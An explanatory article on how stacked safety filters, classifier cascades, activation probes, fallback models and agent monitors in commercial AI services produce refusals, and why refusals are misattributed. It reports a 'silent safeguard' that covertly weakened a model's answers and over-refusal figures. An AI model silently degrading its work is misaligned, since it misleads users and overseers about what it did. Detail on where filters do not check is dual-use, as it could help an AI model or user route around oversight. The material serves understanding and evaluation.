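# Stacked safety filters and how to tell why an AI model refused

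## The parts of an AI service that can refuse a request

A commercial AI service consists of a model, which writes the answer, and other software around it. The model's developer, and often other companies, run components that check who is asking, what the request contains and what the model has produced so far. A *layer* is any component that can stop, replace or alter an answer. The model itself is a layer, since its developer has trained it to decline some requests. A *filter* is a layer separate from the model that checks a request or an output and can block it. Most filters contain a *classifier*, a trained system that scores text or images for a category of content, such as violence or malware.

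A refusal can be a model-written refusal, in which the model declines in its own words, or a filter block, in which a filter stops the answer regardless of what the model would have written. The two can be about equally common. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and counted 794 filter blocks and 790 model-written refusals. Attributing all of these to the model's training would have been wrong in about half the cases.

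### One request, from the account to the answer

Suppose a toxicology student uses a study app whose maker rents a model through a host, the company that runs the model on its cloud. The student attaches a lecture handout and asks how nerve agents stop a person's breathing.

Account checks come first, and they depend more on past requests than on the present one. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that apps send a code for each user, called a safety identifier, so that activity can be traced to one person. Without these codes, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access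 because of suspicious activity. The student might then get an error because of another user's requests in the same app.

An account's standing also affects later layers, so two people can send the same request and get different results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the model GPT-6 Astra, says that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

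The request filter acts before the model writes anything, and it can check much more than the sentence the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. The student's handout could therefore trigger a block that the question alone would not. More than one company may run a filter at this point. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that Microsoft, as host, applies to both prompts and outputs, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that app makers use OpenAI's free moderation service or build their own filter.

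A strong classifier is expensive to run on every request, so developers often put a cheap one in front of it, in what is called a cascade. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects some published figures. Google DeepMind's cheap classifier passes about 8% of traffic to a stronger model, and the cascade performs better than the stronger model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. To guard against biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that checks for the topic, then a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. The strong classifier never receives the requests that the cheap one clears, so it can't correct the cheap one's mistakes on them.

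The system prompt is text that the app's maker places before the conversation. It cannot block anything by itself and works only through the model, which reads it along with the question. If it restricts the model to the course syllabus, the model may politely refuse the student's question for reasons unrelated to the developer's safety rules. Filters also read the system prompt. Anthropic blocks requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that the wording that triggers the block may be in the system prompt or a tool description. The app's user normally can't see either of these.

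The model comes next, and it is trained to refuse some requests. It receives the whole conversation and has more options than a filter. It can decline, ask what the student needs, or explain the physiology without discussing production. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones, and that it applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. Trained behaviour can change a lot between versions. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

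Many services stream their answers, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. An output filter checks the partial answer and can cut it off in the middle of a sentence. Some of these filters are classifiers that work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. OpenAI added such classifiers with GPT-5.6 to guard against cyber abuse. Google's *Safety and content filters* states that a filter removes the blocked answer and gives the model no feedback, so the model can only guess if the user asks why it stopped.

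An additional monitor may check models that act as agents, running commands and using tools. On Astra, a system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action. Through the API, the interface that other programs use, the task stops.

Other checks run after the output is complete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both kinds of check for pictures. A language model first compares the request with the policy and can refuse it. A separate monitor then examines all text and images that go into the image generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. A harmless prompt can pass the early checks and still be blocked because of what the generator drew. OpenAI tested the larger of its two image models on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The system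 blocked 21.9% of them and let an unsafe picture through for 1.09%. The remaining 77.0% produced a safe picture, so the user would not have seen a refusal.

If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI may pause the response mid-stream, run more checks, and then release the response or send nothing. The user sees a delay and perhaps a notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says this does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. A service may also skip filtering. When Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without it, so a prompt that gets an answer in the morning may be blocked in the afternoon even though no rule has changed.

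In the last step, called *fallback*, the service passes a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model to answer. For the Fable models, the substitute is an Opus model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, only a block by a safety classifier triggers fallback, so if Fable itself declines, the refusal stands. Some classifier blocks don't trigger it either, including those for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The substitute has its own safeguards, so a second refusal may come from a different layer than the first. In the API, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a harmless follow-up question can get the weaker model's answer even though no filter blocked it.

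Some review happens after the user receives the answer. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for continuing misuse of its image models, and it suspends some accounts based on what they find. When the student sends another request, the account check uses the updated record.

### The forms a refusal can take

On the user's side, all this machinery comes down to six forms.

| Form | What arrives | Layers that can produce it |
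|---|---|---|
| Model-written text | Ordinary sentences that decline all or part of the request | The model, following its training or the system prompt |
| Canned refusal | A fixed message in place of the answer | A filter run by the developer, the host or the app's maker |
| Error | A failure code | Account checks, request filters, sometimes output filters |
| Empty or cut-off answer | Nothing, or a fragment | Request filters and output filters |
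| Answer from another model | A full answer, usually with a label | Fallback after a filter block |
| Silently weakened answer | What looks like a normal answer, but worse | A silent safeguard |

The form of a refusal is a poor guide to which layer refused, partly because companies report refusals differently. When a filter blocks a prompt, Microsoft returns an error. Anthropic's safety classifiers instead produce a technically successful response with no content and a machine-readable code for why generation stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also lists errors for input that fails validation, including a copyright check. A program that counts only errors will catch these validation failures but miss the classifier blocks.

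The wording of a refusal can also mislead users about where it came from. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* takes its title from a canned refusal that customers of Amazon's cloud division receive. AWS traces refusals on its platform to the model's training, the model suppliers' use policies, and its own protections as host. A customer cannot tell from the message alone whose filters "our" refers to. Text that looks canned may also be the model's own. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, collected 144 refusals in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. The study found a similar stock phrase in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, while newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

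A *silent safeguard* weakens or changes an answer without any notice to the user, which makes it the hardest kind of intervention to detect. Anthropic announced one in June 2026, in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Fable 5. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the card's description of new interventions that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at building frontier language models. A researcher who got a poor answer because of them would have had every reason to blame the model's ability. After an outcry, Anthropic said that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the revised description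 to 11 June, two days after the card first appeared.

### Policy, classifier, threshold and decision

Filtering a request involves four things, and a company can change one while leaving the others alone. The policy is the written rule about what the service allows. The classifier is the system trained to recognise breaches of the policy. The threshold is the classifier score at which the filter blocks a request. The decision is what happened to one request, though people often say "the policy" when they mean a single block.

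An example in Google's documentation includes all four parts. The sample program instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Google's written definition of harassment covers abusive comments "targeting another individual". The classifier gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium. The programmer has set the threshold to the strictest level, which blocks anything that scores low or above, so the filter blocks the answer. If the threshold had been "block only high", the filter would have let the same answer through.

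The universe is not an individual, so this looks like a *false positive*, a block on content that the provider's own policy allows. One cause of false positives is a classifier that cannot tell allowed content from prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of Anthropic filters trained on examples generated from written rules. It reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the classifier's limited grasp of technical material. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness.

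False positives can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A filter that blocks a request inside this margin is therefore working as intended, even though the company doesn't object to that kind of request.

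The parts of a service can change separately, as Anthropic's biology safeguards show. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out benign uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Professional work that could serve both medicine and weapons still fell back to Opus 5, so a student whose question was blocked in July and answered in August would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic had opened the model to toxicology research.

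### Misattribution

*Misattribution* means crediting a refusal to the wrong layer, the wrong category or the wrong company's policy. Avoiding it requires knowing which layer acted, for which category, and under whose policy.

Suppose the host's violence filter flags a photograph in the student's handout, and the app displays "I can't help with that." The student may think that the model wrote this message, that the words "nerve agents" caused the refusal, and that the developer forbids its model to teach toxicology. All three beliefs are false, and correcting one does not correct the others. For example, the app's maker could learn that a filter acted and still complain to the developer about the host's rule.

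Even when the filter's owner is known, it is sometimes hard to say whose policy led to a block. In the stubbed-toe example, Google trained the classifier and defined harassment, but the programmer chose the threshold, and a laxer setting would have prevented the block. A company can also apply different rules to different products. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding agent.

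If evaluators misidentify the layer that refused a request, they can easily misjudge the model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator who scored those blocked tasks as failures would measure the safeguards and learn little about what the model can do.

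## How copyright, child-safety, violence and privacy filters are stacked

Filters for copyright, child abuse, violence and personal data use different methods and act at different stages. Copyright filters mostly compare the model's output with known works. Child-safety filters compare images, usually user uploads, with known abuse images and use classifiers to detect new ones. Violence filters score both the request and the output and block whatever reaches a threshold. Privacy filters search text, most often the output, for identifiers such as names and card numbers. App developers can usually adjust the violence filter and sometimes the privacy filter, but the documented checks for abuse images have no such setting.

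### Copyright

Microsoft uses a yes-or-no classifier to check whether the output matches known text, such as song lyrics, articles or recipes, so there is no severity level to raise or lower. The owner of a text can ask Microsoft to protect it. Because the filter checks only the output, a user can paste in a whole song and ask what it is about, and the filter acts only if the model repeats the lyrics.

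A similar filter compares code the model writes with code in public repositories. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, it can block a match or attach the source and licence to it. Both filters are on by default. Customers can turn them off, but in some cases they would then lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them against copyright claims over outputs.

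When Gemini, Google's family of models, quotes a web page at length, it cites the page. Google's citation filter can also stop the output for what Google calls "potential recitation". Like Microsoft's filter, it detects copying rather than infringement, so a songwriter who asks for her own lyrics produces the same match as anyone else.

Text matching can't protect a cartoon character, since a new drawing of it copies no stored text. Image services therefore check the prompt. Microsoft's default filters for image-generation models include one for "Art and Studio Characters", which acts only on prompts. For DALL-E, an older OpenAI image model, Microsoft also rewrites every prompt before generation, partly to deal with protected material and public figures, so the user may get a different picture from the one requested, with no refusal. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness,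 audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI's video service Sora blocks prompts for audio that imitates living artists or existing works, and accepts takedown requests from creators afterwards.

Anthropic's copyright check, unlike Microsoft's and Google's text filters, applies to the input, so text the user pastes in can cause a failure before the model writes anything.

### Child sexual abuse material

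The main method for finding known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is perceptual hash matching. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the appearance of an image and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that this can identify an image even after someone has resized, compressed or otherwise altered it. A company needs a hashing program, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of hashes. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supply lists.

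Hash matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued, so companies add classifiers to detect new ones. OpenAI compares images with hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and runs Thorn's classifier on content that users upload. Google's classifier, which other companies can also use, assigns each image a priority for human review. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material and reports that Thorn's and Google's account for most of the disclosed use. Services that share a classifier are likely to share its mistakes. The article calls on makers to publish accuracy figures in model cards, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* now lists such a card for OpenAI's own CSAM image classifier.

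Amazon scanned billions of pieces of public content before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.60% to be false positives. That rate doesn't carry over to users' requests, because it depends heavily on how rare the material is in what a company scans. When the material is very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Still, a CSAM flag on its own is weak evidence that an image was illegal.

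Hash matching and image classifiers don't check words, so companies use separate classifiers for text, and the category names can mislead. OpenAI's free moderation service has a category called "sexual/minors" that works only on text, and OpenAI warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. Microsoft has no separate text category for child abuse and includes it under "sexual", at the highest severity. A customer who sees a "sexual" flag there can't tell from the category name whether the filter detected pornography or a reference to abuse.

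### Violence

Violence filters have no list of known items to match against, so they rely on scores. A score can measure how likely content is to belong to a category or how severe it is. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that uses only likelihood, so a mild but unmistakable threat can score high. Microsoft's filter scores severity. Google's produces both scores, and they can differ. In one of Google's examples, an answer has a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content but a severity of 0.43, which counts as medium.

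By default, Google's API uses both the probability and severity scores and blocks an answer if either reaches the threshold. Its web console uses only the probability score. An answer with low probability and high severity can therefore be allowed in the console but blocked in the API, even if the programmer chose the same threshold in both.

The companies also disagree about what violence is.

| Provider | Nearest category | What it covers | What the filter scores |
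|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Violence | Physical acts meant to hurt, damage or kill; weapons | Severity |
| AWS | Violence | Glorifying physical harm or threatening it | Likelihood |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Violence, with a graphic subcategory | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Each category separately |
| Google | None; the nearest are dangerous content and harassment | Enabling harmful activities; threats and abuse aimed at a person | Likelihood, or likelihood and severity |

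The sentence "The defendant broke the man's jaw" clearly fits the definition of violence in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), because it depicts an injury. It doesn't fit AWS's definition, because it neither glorifies nor threatens harm. Microsoft would count it as violence but probably rate its severity as safe or low, and Google has no category for it. An evaluator who compares "violence refusals" across these services is therefore comparing different rules.

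Even one company's written severity scale can be ambiguous. Microsoft rates violent terms as safe in contexts such as news, education, history or medicine. It rates fictional violence and brief mentions of death as low. Graphic depictions and threats are medium, as are references to genocide or known mass shootings, even when the text doesn't endorse them. Terrorist propaganda and plans for attacks are high. A history lesson on the Holocaust fits both "safe", because it is history, and "medium", because it refers to genocide. The default text filter allows safe and low content and blocks medium and high, so the classifier's rating determines whether the lesson is blocked.

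Microsoft's default is stricter for image-generation models and blocks low-severity content as well. A novelist could therefore get a description of a battle from a text model but have an image of it blocked on the same platform.

Filter settings are easy to misread because "high" has opposite meanings on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. On Amazon's, a filter strength of "high" is the strictest setting and blocks content classified as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. On Microsoft's, a threshold of "high" is the laxest of the ordinary settings and blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the low threshold. Its page on severity levels labels that threshold "least restrictive", although the same line states that it flags everything from low severity upwards. *Configure content filters* correctly describes it as the strictest.

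Category labels also vary in reliability. OpenAI tested its moderation model on text and scored each category on a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.875 for violence but 0.822 for graphic violence, and 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment. Every subcategory scored lower than its parent category. Part of the gap may arise because the measure tends to be lower for rarer content, but the broad label is still more trustworthy than the narrow one when diagnosing a block.

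### Personal data

AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* gives the most detailed account of how a filter recognises personally identifiable information (PII). A trained model looks for 31 built-in types, including names, ages, addresses, passwords and passport numbers. It uses the surrounding words to tell them apart, so it treats "Jane Doe" as a name but "Jane Doe Street" as an address. A city mentioned alone doesn't count as an address. The filter works less well on single words and short phrases, which give it little context. For items with a fixed format, such as booking numbers, the customer can write a pattern and the filter flags any text that matches.

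The built-in types describe kinds of information and don't distinguish private people from public figures, so an app that blocks names could refuse a question about a head of state.

The customer chooses what happens after a match. The filter can block the whole text, replace the item with a label such as {NAME}, or only report the match, and the customer can choose differently for requests and outputs. If the filter masks a name in the request, the model never receives the name and can't use it in the answer. The user sees an incomplete answer instead of a refusal. In agents, the filter doesn't check the data that a model passes to a tool or the results that come back, so an agent could write a person's email address into a file undetected.

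Microsoft's personal-data filter is a preview feature that is off by default and checks only outputs. Google's filter also checks outputs but can't be adjusted, and it covers what Google calls sensitive personal information, which may not include every name. For images, privacy checks can also apply to the prompt. Microsoft's defaults for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two older OpenAI models that accept images, include a filter on prompts that ask the model to identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

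### The documented stacks

Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe filters for most of the four subjects, though not always as separate categories.

| Subject | Google (Gemini) | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Output; citation filter | Output for text and code; prompt for image generation | No such filter among the configurable ones |
| Child abuse | Prompt and output; fixed | Prompt and output, within the "sexual" category | Images; run by AWS itself |
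| Violence | No such category | Prompt and output; adjustable | Prompt and output; the customer sets it up |
| Personal data | Output; fixed | Output; off by default | Prompt and output; the customer sets it up |

Google lets customers adjust its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, these filters are off by default. If a recent Gemini model declines to describe a fight and the customer hasn't changed any settings, these filters can't be the reason, and the refusal most likely came from the model itself. Google also offers a filter for jailbreak attempts, which is off by default too. Customers can't turn off the filters for child abuse and personal data.

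Microsoft turns more filters on by default and gives customers less freedom to remove them. Any customer can change the severity thresholds, but turning off the harm filters for OpenAI's models requires Microsoft's approval. A programmer can also name a different filter configuration in a request, which overrides the usual one for that request only, so two identical prompts to the same deployment can pass through different filters. The override doesn't work for chats with images, which get the default filter.

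For agents, Microsoft applies filters at up to four points: the user's input, the data an agent sends to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. If an agent has its own guardrail (a set of filters), that guardrail completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence filter has a high threshold, while the agent's has a low threshold and covers only the user's input and the final output. The low threshold applies at those two points, and nothing checks the data sent to or from tools for violence. A developer who checks the model's settings to explain a block will therefore see a threshold that doesn't apply to the agent.

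Amazon leaves most of the design to its customers. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. A customer can add forbidden topics, banned words, personal-data filters and checks on whether sources support an answer. Since the word filter matches exact phrases, a customer could use it to block particular lyrics, but would have to enter every line.

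According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the input against all its input rules in parallel. If any rule blocks the input, the user gets a canned refusal written by the AWS customer, and the service discards any work the model has done. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer and either returns it, masks parts of it or replaces it with a canned refusal.

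AWS updates the classifiers behind these filters automatically, while Google changes its adjustable filters only for new models, not for those already released. If a customer can't reproduce last month's block on AWS, the classifier may have changed even if the guardrail's settings and the model are the same.

OpenAI's filters depend on the product. The moderation service returns flags and scores in 13 categories, and the app's developer decides whether to block anything. None of the categories covers copyright or personal data. For video, the Sora 2 system card describes checks on the prompt, which can prevent generation, and checks on the finished video. OpenAI runs safety models on the frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene, so even a line of dialogue that wasn't in the prompt can cause a block.

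The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 breaks its test results down by category. For the larger model they differ sharply between sexual content and violence:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

Unsafe pictures got through about equally rarely in both categories. Counting only refusals would wrongly suggest that OpenAI is far more tolerant of violence, because most of the violent prompts led to a picture that broke no rule. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

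Anthropic's documentation lists classifier blocks, failed validation and model-written refusals. Of the four subjects here, only copyright has its own check in that list. Anthropic's classifiers have concentrated on other dangers. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes filters for an older model that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These filters can also react to text that resembles a disguised message, so a programmer could trigger one with something as harmless as the long strings of letters and digits that label versions of code. Claude itself is the layer most likely to refuse an ordinary description of an assault.

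### Filters that hosts add

A customer who uses a model through a host may also face the host's filters. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks images in requests to Anthropic's models for suspected CSAM. Google runs it separately from the filters that Anthropic supplies with Claude. It doesn't check text or Claude's responses. If it wrongly flags a family photograph, the customer needs to complain to Google, because neither Claude nor Anthropic's filters caused the error.

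Amazon has a comparable layer, which operates whether or not the customer has built a guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use hash matching or classifiers to find CSAM in images that customers send. In the version of the page for AWS's European cloud, the check also covers images that models produce. AWS may report what it finds to NCMEC, so a false positive can have consequences beyond a failed request.

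The European edition also says that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Some eligible customers can avoid this storage. The analysis is offline, so it can't have stopped a particular answer, though AWS may later suspend a customer who breaks its terms or doesn't respond to its questions.

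Knowing that a model runs on Microsoft's cloud isn't always enough to tell which filters apply. Microsoft applies its own filters to the models it sells directly, and says customers can switch the filter off for individual deployments of some other models in its catalogue. For two of Meta's Llama models that accept images, Microsoft's filters check only the text. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the Claude service even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, and that Anthropic reviews content flagged by its own safety systems.

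### A court report, stage by stage

Suppose a journalist pastes a court report into an app that uses an OpenAI text model on Microsoft's cloud with the default filters, and asks for a summary. The report quotes several lines of a song that the defendant sent to the 12-year-old victim, names the victim, and describes a physical assault.

Microsoft's filters first check the request, including the whole report. Court reporting is close to the news and official contexts that Microsoft rates as safe, so the violence filter should let it through. But if the report describes the injuries in graphic detail, the filter may rate it medium and return an error, and nothing later in the stack runs. The lyrics and the victim's name don't trigger a filter at this stage, because the default filters don't check text prompts for either.

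If the assault was sexual, a block is much more likely. Microsoft's highest severity level for sexual content includes any "explicit or potential reference to underage sex". The definitions make allowances for media and education, but a classifier could easily rate a factual account of child abuse as high severity.

The model may then decline the task, or it may write a summary that leaves out the child's name and describes the song without quoting it. Output filters check what it writes. If the summary repeats the lyrics, the protected-text filter can stop the answer. The violence filter also checks the summary, which is likely to be less graphic than the report. If the summary includes the child's name, the name gets through unless the app's maker has turned on the personal-data filter.

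On other platforms, different parts of the same report could cause a block.

| Part of the report | Amazon, with a customer's guardrail | Gemini on Google's cloud, default settings | Claude through Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | No copyright filter | Citation filter, on the output | Copyright validation, on the request |
| Victim's name and age | Personal-data filter, on the request, the output or both | Fixed filter on the output, if the details count as sensitive | The model may leave them out |
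| Description of the assault | Violence filter, on the request, the output or both | Adjustable filters are off; the model may decline | The model may decline |

On Amazon's platform, the guardrail might mask personal data in the request. The model would then receive {NAME} wherever the report named the child, the defendant or a witness, and it might mix these people up in the summary. The journalist could easily think the model had misread the report.

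The format of the report can also affect whether the request is blocked. If the journalist pastes it as text, the checks for abuse images have nothing to examine. But if the journalist sends scanned pages to Claude through Google, Google's classifier checks every scan before Claude can answer, and a photograph of the victim among the exhibits could stop a request that would have gone through as text.

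## Which filter acts first and what that hides

A request like the journalist's can break several rules at once, but a service needs only one block to refuse it. If the service stops checking after the first block, it logs only that cause. The first block then *masks* every later layer that would also have refused the request.

Suppose 1,000 prompts go through two filters. On its own, the copyright filter would flag 40 of them and the violence filter 50. Thirty prompts, perhaps violent song lyrics, are in both groups. The service blocks 60 prompts in either order, but the log changes:

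| | Copyright filter first | Violence filter first | Both filters check every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged under copyright | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Logged under violence | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Prompts blocked | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Anyone who read only the log would attribute two-thirds of the blocks to copyright in the first case and a sixth in the second.

The 30 shared prompts produce *overdetermined refusals*, meaning that if the service removed the filter that blocked them, the other filter would block them instead. Suppose the copyright filter runs first and the service switches it off. Users then get answers to only 10 of the 40 prompts it had blocked. The other 30 move to the violence column, which rises from 20 to 50 although neither the violence filter nor the traffic has changed.

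### Checks in sequence

When checks run one after another and stop at the first block, their order determines the recorded cause. Website firewalls have the same problem. CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* describes how this set of firewall rules used to block a request as soon as any rule matched. This saved time, but the log showed only the first threat detected.

Since version 3.0, CRS has by default run all its rules on a request before deciding whether to block it. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a critical match adds 5 points, a warning adds 3, and the firewall blocks a request that reaches 5. The log can then list every rule that matched, but a block may no longer have a single cause. For example, two warnings total 6 points, so together they block a request that neither would block alone. Removing either rule would let that request through, whereas an overdetermined refusal would still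 happen if one rule were removed.

CRS also has an optional setting that blocks a request earlier, after the firewall has read its headers (the technical details sent ahead of the content). According to CRS, this hides alerts, because the firewall never inspects the body of a request it has already blocked. Once an administrator fixes a false positive in the headers, the body of the same request may trigger new ones.

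AI services run their stages in order, however each stage works internally. If a filter blocks the request, an observer can't tell whether the model would have refused it or whether an output filter would have caught the response.

### Checks in parallel

When checks run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one. The recorded cause of a refusal depends on what the service does with the remaining checks after one blocks the request.

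Traefik makes gateway software that passes traffic between apps and AI models. Its *Parallel LLM Guard* describes a gateway that returns the result of the first check that blocks and cancels the rest, so the recorded cause is whichever blocking check finished first. If each filter in the earlier example finished first on half of the 30 shared prompts, the log would show 25 copyright blocks and 35 violence blocks. Rerunning the same prompts or moving one filter to a faster server could change these numbers.

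An error in one filter can also hide a block by another. If one of Traefik's checks returns an error, the gateway cancels the others and reports a server error, even if another check would have blocked the request.

The chip maker NVIDIA also sells guardrail software that can keep a fuller record. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* describes an optional log that lists each check that ran, its decision, and whether it stopped the request. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks a customer service assistant for a joke about quantum gravity. The topic check blocks the request, and the user receives only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The user could easily mistake this for a safety refusal, but a developer could see in the log that the topic check stopped the request.

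NVIDIA advises developers to run checks in sequence while debugging or when a check alters the input. Parallel checks that edit the same text can interfere with each other, so the result depends on their timing. For example, if a privacy filter that replaces names with labels runs in parallel with a violence filter, the violence filter might score the original text on one run and the masked text on another.

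### A cheap check before a costlier one

In a cascade, the recorded cause of a refusal depends on which stage makes the final decision. The 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* describes two Anthropic designs that differ in which stage that is.

In the simpler design, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times the size. Only the larger classifier can refuse a request, so Anthropic could let the smaller one flag many harmless requests without inconveniencing users.

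The later design, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a *probe*, a very cheap classifier that works on the model's activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier scores the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

When the system combines the probe's and classifier's scores, neither stage is the sole cause of a block. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero, the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1. The combined score is 0.65, so the system blocks a conversation that the classifier would have passed on its own.

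*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides the clear cases, which score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and passes the rest to a language model that takes more compute to run. Either stage can therefore cause a block, so the log needs to record which one did.

An escalation also means different things at different companies. The first stage of OpenAI's biology cascade detects a topic, so an ordinary question about cells can reach the second stage, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts.

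Anthropic's older system had one filter for requests and another for answers, whereas its newer classifiers judge the two together. An answer can look harmless when read without the request. If one of the newer classifiers stops an answer halfway, the timing doesn't show whether the request or the answer caused the stop, because the classifier scored them as a pair.

Anthropic tested the Sonnet 4.5 system for a month in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated conversations. The log has no second-stage score for the 94.5% of traffic that the probe did not escalate.

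Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some correct refusals. Compared with the paper's own version of the older two-filter design, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the reduction is only about a third. The simpler cascade refused less than the final system, at 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much compute.

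### Checks on output as it streams

When filters check an answer while the model is still writing it, the recorded cause of a refusal depends partly on where the offending passages appear. Suppose an answer would quote song lyrics in its first paragraph and describe a stabbing in its third. The copyright filter stops the answer at the lyrics, so the model never writes the third paragraph, and the violence filter would not flag the saved text if it were run afterwards.

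By default, Microsoft holds back each chunk of text until the filters have passed it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the user immediately and checks it afterwards. In this mode, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of a violation.

Microsoft illustrates this mode with a request to an older OpenAI model for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The prompt passes, and the song begins to appear. A message then marks the text as safe in the categories of hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message covers the same roughly 990 characters and stops the stream because the copyright filter has detected protected text. A program that read only the first of these messages would treat the answer as having passed.

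Filter results can also arrive after the model has finished. In Microsoft's example of a harmless answer, the last filter results follow the message that marks a normal ending. A program that stops reading at that message will miss them.

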